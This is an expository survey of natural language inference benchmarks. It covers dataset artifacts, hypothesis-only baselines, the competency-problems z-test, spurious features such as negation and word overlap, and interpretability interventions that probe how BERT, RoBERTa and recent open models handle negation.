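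For the added negation, training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap between the ordinary and altered items. That is too few to teach a model much about negation, but enough to teach it to ignore a fixed ending. The original failure was therefore easy to correct, but ESIM may still mishandle a "not" that changes the correct label.

Fine-tuning ESIM on just 100 of the numerical items closed the whole gap, which was surprising because the items were supposed to require arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could label over 80% of the set correctly. For instance, about 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. ESIM had probably learned such patterns, which then hurt its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

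MoNLI's negated pairs produced two of these outcomes. ESIM and BERT both learned to label the pairs, but only ESIM lost much accuracy on SNLI. Whether accuracy on the original benchmark falls therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

The result also depends on how many examples are added. BERT needed about 400 of Min and colleagues' added pairs to learn to handle swapped subjects and objects, and would have looked much less capable if they had stopped at 100. The method is also uninformative when nearly all the items have the same label, because the model can succeed by learning to give that label. Liu and colleagues mention an antonym test containing only contradictions, and Glockner's set would have much the same problem.

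### What a sound breakdown includes

- Accuracy for each rule and each label, with the number of items and of distinct templates or source sentences.
- The score of a program that always gives the same answer.
- Human accuracy on the same items, under the same instructions as the model.
- An interval for each score that allows for related items.
- Results from several training runs, or from repeated answers and different prompts for a prompted model.

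The 100 BERT runs come close to this for HANS. Each cell below gives the mean and, in parentheses, the range:

| Construction | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Average of the two means | Always "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 100% (98–100%) | 41% (4–76%) | 70% | 50% |
| Conjunction | 83% (72–92%) | 45% (12–72%) | 64% | 50% |
| Passive | 100% (99–100%) | 1% (0–4%) | 50% | 50% |

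BERT could usually make some use of the grammar in the first two constructions, but it gave nearly the same answer every time for passives. The table doesn't include human accuracy for each construction. The crowd workers' averages cover all the HANS templates together, so they can't show whether people also find conjunctions harder than passives.

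## Do the errors show pattern matching or reasoning?

BERT labels nearly every HANS item "entailment", and the natural explanation is that it judges each pair by its shared words. For this to be right, shared words must predict the label in the training data, the model must have learned this clue, and the clue, rather than something else about the test items, must cause the errors. Even then, the model may have a better method that the clue overrides, so the errors don't prove that it can't reason.

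### Does a full model use the clues?

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that clues exist, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it sees both sentences. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the baseline to a person learning a task from examples with the relevant part removed. That person would have to rely on accidental clues, but might learn the task properly from complete examples.

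Srikanth and Rudinger trained one copy of RoBERTa-base on complete SNLI pairs and another on the hypotheses alone. The first copy scored 91% and the second 70%. They then selected test items that either the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They rewrote each premise to make a different label correct, but left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. In the new premise, she is on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is an entailment.

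These are the results for the RoBERTa copy that sees both sentences, with 50 items for each change of label:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa averaged 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers and got very few of these items right. The word-counting model, which takes both sentences as input, scored 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, even on items with strong clues in the hypothesis.

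The 42% is an exception to Srikanth and Rudinger's description of accuracy as consistently above 70%. SNLI's neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a modifier, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutral even when the new premise supported them. The labels were also not fully certain. If they were evenly spread, a second researcher agreed with about 85% of them, so RoBERTa's 73% was about 12 points below a person's score.

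Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline shows only that a model *might* ignore the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and to prompted models, and found that some models do rely on clues in part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

### A failed baseline does not clear a dataset

The opposite inference is unsafe too. If a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance, the dataset may still contain a trivial clue that involves both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial case by adding one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

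| Letter in the premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every letter can go with every label, so neither letter alone predicts the label. A model that sees both can get a perfect score by memorizing the label for each of the nine combinations, without reading the rest of the text.

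Feng and colleagues then looked for clues of this kind in SNLI. A BERT model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. The gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of those items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun is "camera". Adding the noun changed the model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", which is correct. The most similar training pairs include some about children smiling at a camera.

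The extra noun can sometimes help a person, although Feng and colleagues consider it useless. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Someone who knows that many toys are trains could reasonably lean towards "entailment". Part of the 15% may therefore reflect knowledge of words rather than an artifact.

### Should any single word predict the label?

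Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict way to decide which clues are artifacts. They argue that in a test of language understanding, every label should be equally likely given any single word, and they call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. "Amazing", for example, usually appears in favorable reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader takes the whole sentence into account.

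To test a word, they compare the share of its uses that have a given label, p̂, with the expected share, p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. In the earlier invented example, "no" occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them in contradictions. Its z is (0.8 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000), or about 31. The next table adds two more invented words and compares z with pointwise mutual information (PMI), calculated here without smoothing:

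| Word | Uses | Share in contradictions | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 1,000 | 80% | 0.88 | 31.3 |
| A rare word | 10 | 100% | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| A common word | 20,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 20.0 |

PMI ranks the rare word first and the common word last. The z-test ranks the rare word last, because ten uses are much weaker evidence of a link than 1,000 or 20,000. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would seem linked to a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, which the rare word doesn't reach.

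Many words in SNLI exceed the threshold, including common ones. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral, as we might expect if workers often added a purpose, and "there" has the highest score for entailment.

A word can have a high z without being a powerful clue, because z also rises with the word's frequency. If "no" occurred ten times as often with the same 80% share, its z would rise to 99, but it would predict the label no better. Larger datasets will therefore seem to have more artifacts even if their writers were no more biased. Collecting more data in the same way won't remove the bias.

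To test whether models learn these links, Gardner and colleagues gave an ALBERT model trained on SNLI a single word as the premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are very unnatural. The result suggests that the model has learned a default answer for some words, but the RoBERTa experiment shows that a premise can often override that default.

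Their analysis also implies that, for data with two labels and under strong simplifying assumptions, an editing rule removes single-word clues if its edits change the label about half the time. A rule that always changes the label can leave the clues in place or create new ones.

### Some links between words and labels are legitimate

Removing every such link could also remove knowledge that a reader needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that people constantly fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little. A model trained on a perfectly balanced dataset would have no reason to learn them.

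Balance is also a poor guide to what affects the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a favorable review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change whether "The pizza was delicious" is favorable. Conversely, suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of these four sentences:

| Review | Sentiment |
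|---|---|
| It was delicious | Favorable |
| It wasn't disappointing | Favorable |
| It was disappointing | Unfavorable |
| It wasn't delicious | Unfavorable |

Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that word counts alone can't identify a harmful clue, because someone has to know which changes should affect the answer.

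Researchers also need that knowledge to design tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a small edit that should change the label. A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test, so a sound evaluation needs both kinds.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies this reasoning to negation. It distinguishes a word's probability of necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if the word is replaced, from its probability of sufficiency, which is how likely the word is to produce the label when added to other examples. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A reader can't label "The differential will ___ grow" without knowing whether the missing word is "not". A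 model should therefore rely on "not", and it goes wrong only when it neglects the rest of the pair.

The same is true of shared words, which makes errors on HANS harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS and on ordinary MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise:

| Model | HANS: entailed | HANS: not entailed | MultiNLI, high overlap: entailed | MultiNLI, high overlap: not entailed |
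|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

If high overlap alone made a model answer "entailment", both models should have failed on the MultiNLI pairs too. Joshi and colleagues suggest that some of the HANS errors come from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. That seems right, but the MultiNLI pairs are also easier because up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words can be missing from the premise, and one of them may be a "not" or an antonym. McCoy and colleagues found that about half of MultiNLI's counterexamples to the overlap shortcut have a negation only in the premise. A model could get many of these pairs right by answering "entailment" when overlap is high unless it finds a negation.

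### Is breaking a rule a failure to understand?

A more radical objection is that these tests measure the wrong thing. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* that people produce and interpret language by combining a vast number of learned constructions, whose meanings depend on context, rather than by applying strict rules to words. For example, the "red" in "red hair" is closer to orange, and a green card need not be green. So a language model that breaks a logical rule may be behaving as a person would.

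Weissweiler and colleagues apply this argument directly to NLI. Someone who hears "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed" usually looks for a sensible interpretation, perhaps that the boy is sad but not clinically depressed, rather than calling it a contradiction. If Anne is "higher" than Bob and Bob is "higher" than Anne, one of them may have climbed past the other, or Bob may be high on drugs. They conclude that NLI tests may overestimate or underestimate how well models understand language.

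This is a strong argument against treating every official label as a fact about language. It applies well to SNLI's same-event convention and to questions such as "Is it not correct that…?", which people can reasonably interpret in two ways. It is a much weaker defense of the errors described here, because people took some of the same tests. Crowd workers got about three quarters of the non-entailed HANS items right, while BERT got very few. People understand language flexibly and still notice that "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't mean that the lawyer visited the doctors.

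The errors also look too uniform to come from a reader adapting to context. After training on SNLI, BERT answered MoNLI's negated pairs almost exactly as if the "not" were absent.

Weissweiler and colleagues recommend testing models on natural sentences and on the meanings of constructions. Scivetti and colleagues took a similar approach and found that GPT-4o did far worse than people on look-alike sentences such as "I bought the apples fresh". A benchmark built around constructions can evidently expose failures too.

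### Testing what happens inside a model

Accuracy can't fully distinguish reasoning from a shortcut, because both can give the same answers. Researchers can instead look for the steps of a valid procedure inside the model. A common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read specific information from the model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

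An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses a particular reasoning procedure. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model used that procedure.

Geiger and colleagues did this with the BERT model they had trained on MoNLI's negated pairs. The procedure they looked for works out which of the two swapped words is more general, reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not", and gives the label. Here is an invented example:

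| Input | Premise → hypothesis | Relation between the words | "Not"? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | They are not planting trees → They are not planting elms | general to specific | yes | Entailment |
| Source | She owns pugs → She owns dogs | specific to general | no | Entailment |
| Original with the source's relation | – | specific to general | yes | Neutral |

Both inputs are entailments, so copying the source's answer would leave the model's output as "entailment". If the output changes to "neutral", the copied part probably encoded the relation between the words, and the model combined that relation with the "not" in the original input.

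Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation and chose the most promising one, at the swapped word in the hypothesis after the third of BERT's 12 layers. They made about seven million interventions there, one for every pair of MoNLI items. BERT behaved as the procedure predicts throughout four groups of items, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If the interventions had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth.

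This evidence is real but limited. The largest group contains less than 4% of MoNLI's 2,678 items and only 13 of its 69 more specific words. The researchers also searched for groups that fit, and ruling out random effects leaves other procedures possible. But they tested only one location thoroughly, and BERT may store the relation elsewhere for other words. They conclude that BERT "partially embeds" a theory of how negation reverses these inferences.

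### A working mechanism that a shortcut overrides

A model can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) shows this in six open models, using sentence completion instead of NLI. The researchers gave the models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…" and compared the probabilities of two possible next words.

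The models chose the right word for 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right word. For example, a model might consider "bird" 50 times as likely as "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", but only twice as likely after "An animal that cannot fly is a". It would still answer "bird", even though the negation made "dog" relatively more likely.

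That measure is lenient because it counts anything that makes a model less sure of its usual answer. Better evidence comes from interventions on attention, the part of the network that carries information from one word to another. When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. Those layers had apparently been promoting words associated with the negated term, as if the "not" were absent. But the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they tested on, which probably exaggerates the gain, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

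They also examined how the models represent a negated phrase. Given "not gas", the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 promoted words such as "solid". These layers promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples and suppressed words related to the original term in over 30%. The model seems mainly to build a meaning for "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, to suppress "gas".

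These results offer one possible explanation for why some models named Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. The models may have processed the "not" but failed to overcome the strong association between Spain and Madrid. Nobody has shown that the same late layers cause errors in NLI.

### Separate signals for "same event" and "same polarity"

Doan and colleagues looked for a valid procedure in models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task. Given one or more assumptions, the models had to judge whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined, which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. They propose that the models compute

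r = Σ mᵢ × pᵢ × q

Here mᵢ is 1 if assumption i describes the same event as the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The polarity of the assumption, pᵢ, is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and q is the polarity of the claim. The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" if it is 0:

| Assumption | Claim | m | p | q | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
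| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Cannot be determined |

Doan and colleagues screened seven models, and four failed on mismatched events like the one in the last row. OLMo 3 scored 57.4% and Granite 4.1 scored 51.7%, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 each scored 0.1% because they answered "true" to almost everything. The team analyzed two of the three models that passed, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so the findings apply only to models that can do the task.

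For each quantity in the formula, they trained a search to find a small part of the internal state that seemed to carry it. They then copied that part from one prompt to another, leaving the model itself unchanged. The table shows how often the answer matched the formula's prediction when they intervened at the end of the claim. Each figure is the lowest over several checks, which were meant to rule out other explanations such as copying the source prompt's answer:

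| Signal | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 88.1% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4% | 90.7% |

The event and agreement signals also worked together. The researchers took a prompt with mismatched events and inserted a "same event" signal and an agreement signal from two other prompts. The answer changed to the predicted "true" or "false" in 92% to 99% of cases for Qwen and 63% to 92% for Phi. Inserting only one of the signals had this effect in at most 12.5% of cases.

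The near-perfect agreement scores may simply reflect the model's decision, because when the events match, agreeing polarities always make the claim true and disagreeing ones always make it false. Doan and colleagues also copied the agreement signal from a prompt with mismatched events into one with matching events. When both prompts had the same agreement value, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The copied signal nearly always reversed the answer, whichever value it was supposed to carry. The evidence for a separate event signal is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general representation of agreement.

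Both signals partly carried over to real sentences. From MultiNLI, the researchers took 155 groups of four pairs that differ in where the negation appears, and another 101 groups in which every pair is neutral. They reused the signals they had found in the artificial sentences:

| Test on MultiNLI | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, no intervention | 54.8% | 80.2% |
| Insert an agreement signal with the same value | 60.4% | 81.6% |
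| Insert an agreement signal with the opposite value | 65.3% | 83.2% |
| Change "true" or "false" to "cannot be determined" | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| Change "cannot be determined" to "true" or "false" | 65.7% | 63.9% |

For Qwen, the agreement signal produced the predicted label about as often as the model labels these pairs correctly without intervention. Making either model treat mismatched events as the same was harder, perhaps because real sentences can describe one event in many different words.

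The groups of four were also chosen to fit the formula, since negating either sentence reverses the label and negating both restores it. Many inferences don't work this way. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" rules out "John visited PlaceA", but the subjects differ, so under the formula they count as different events and the label is "cannot be determined". A model that gets this pair right must be using something the formula leaves out.
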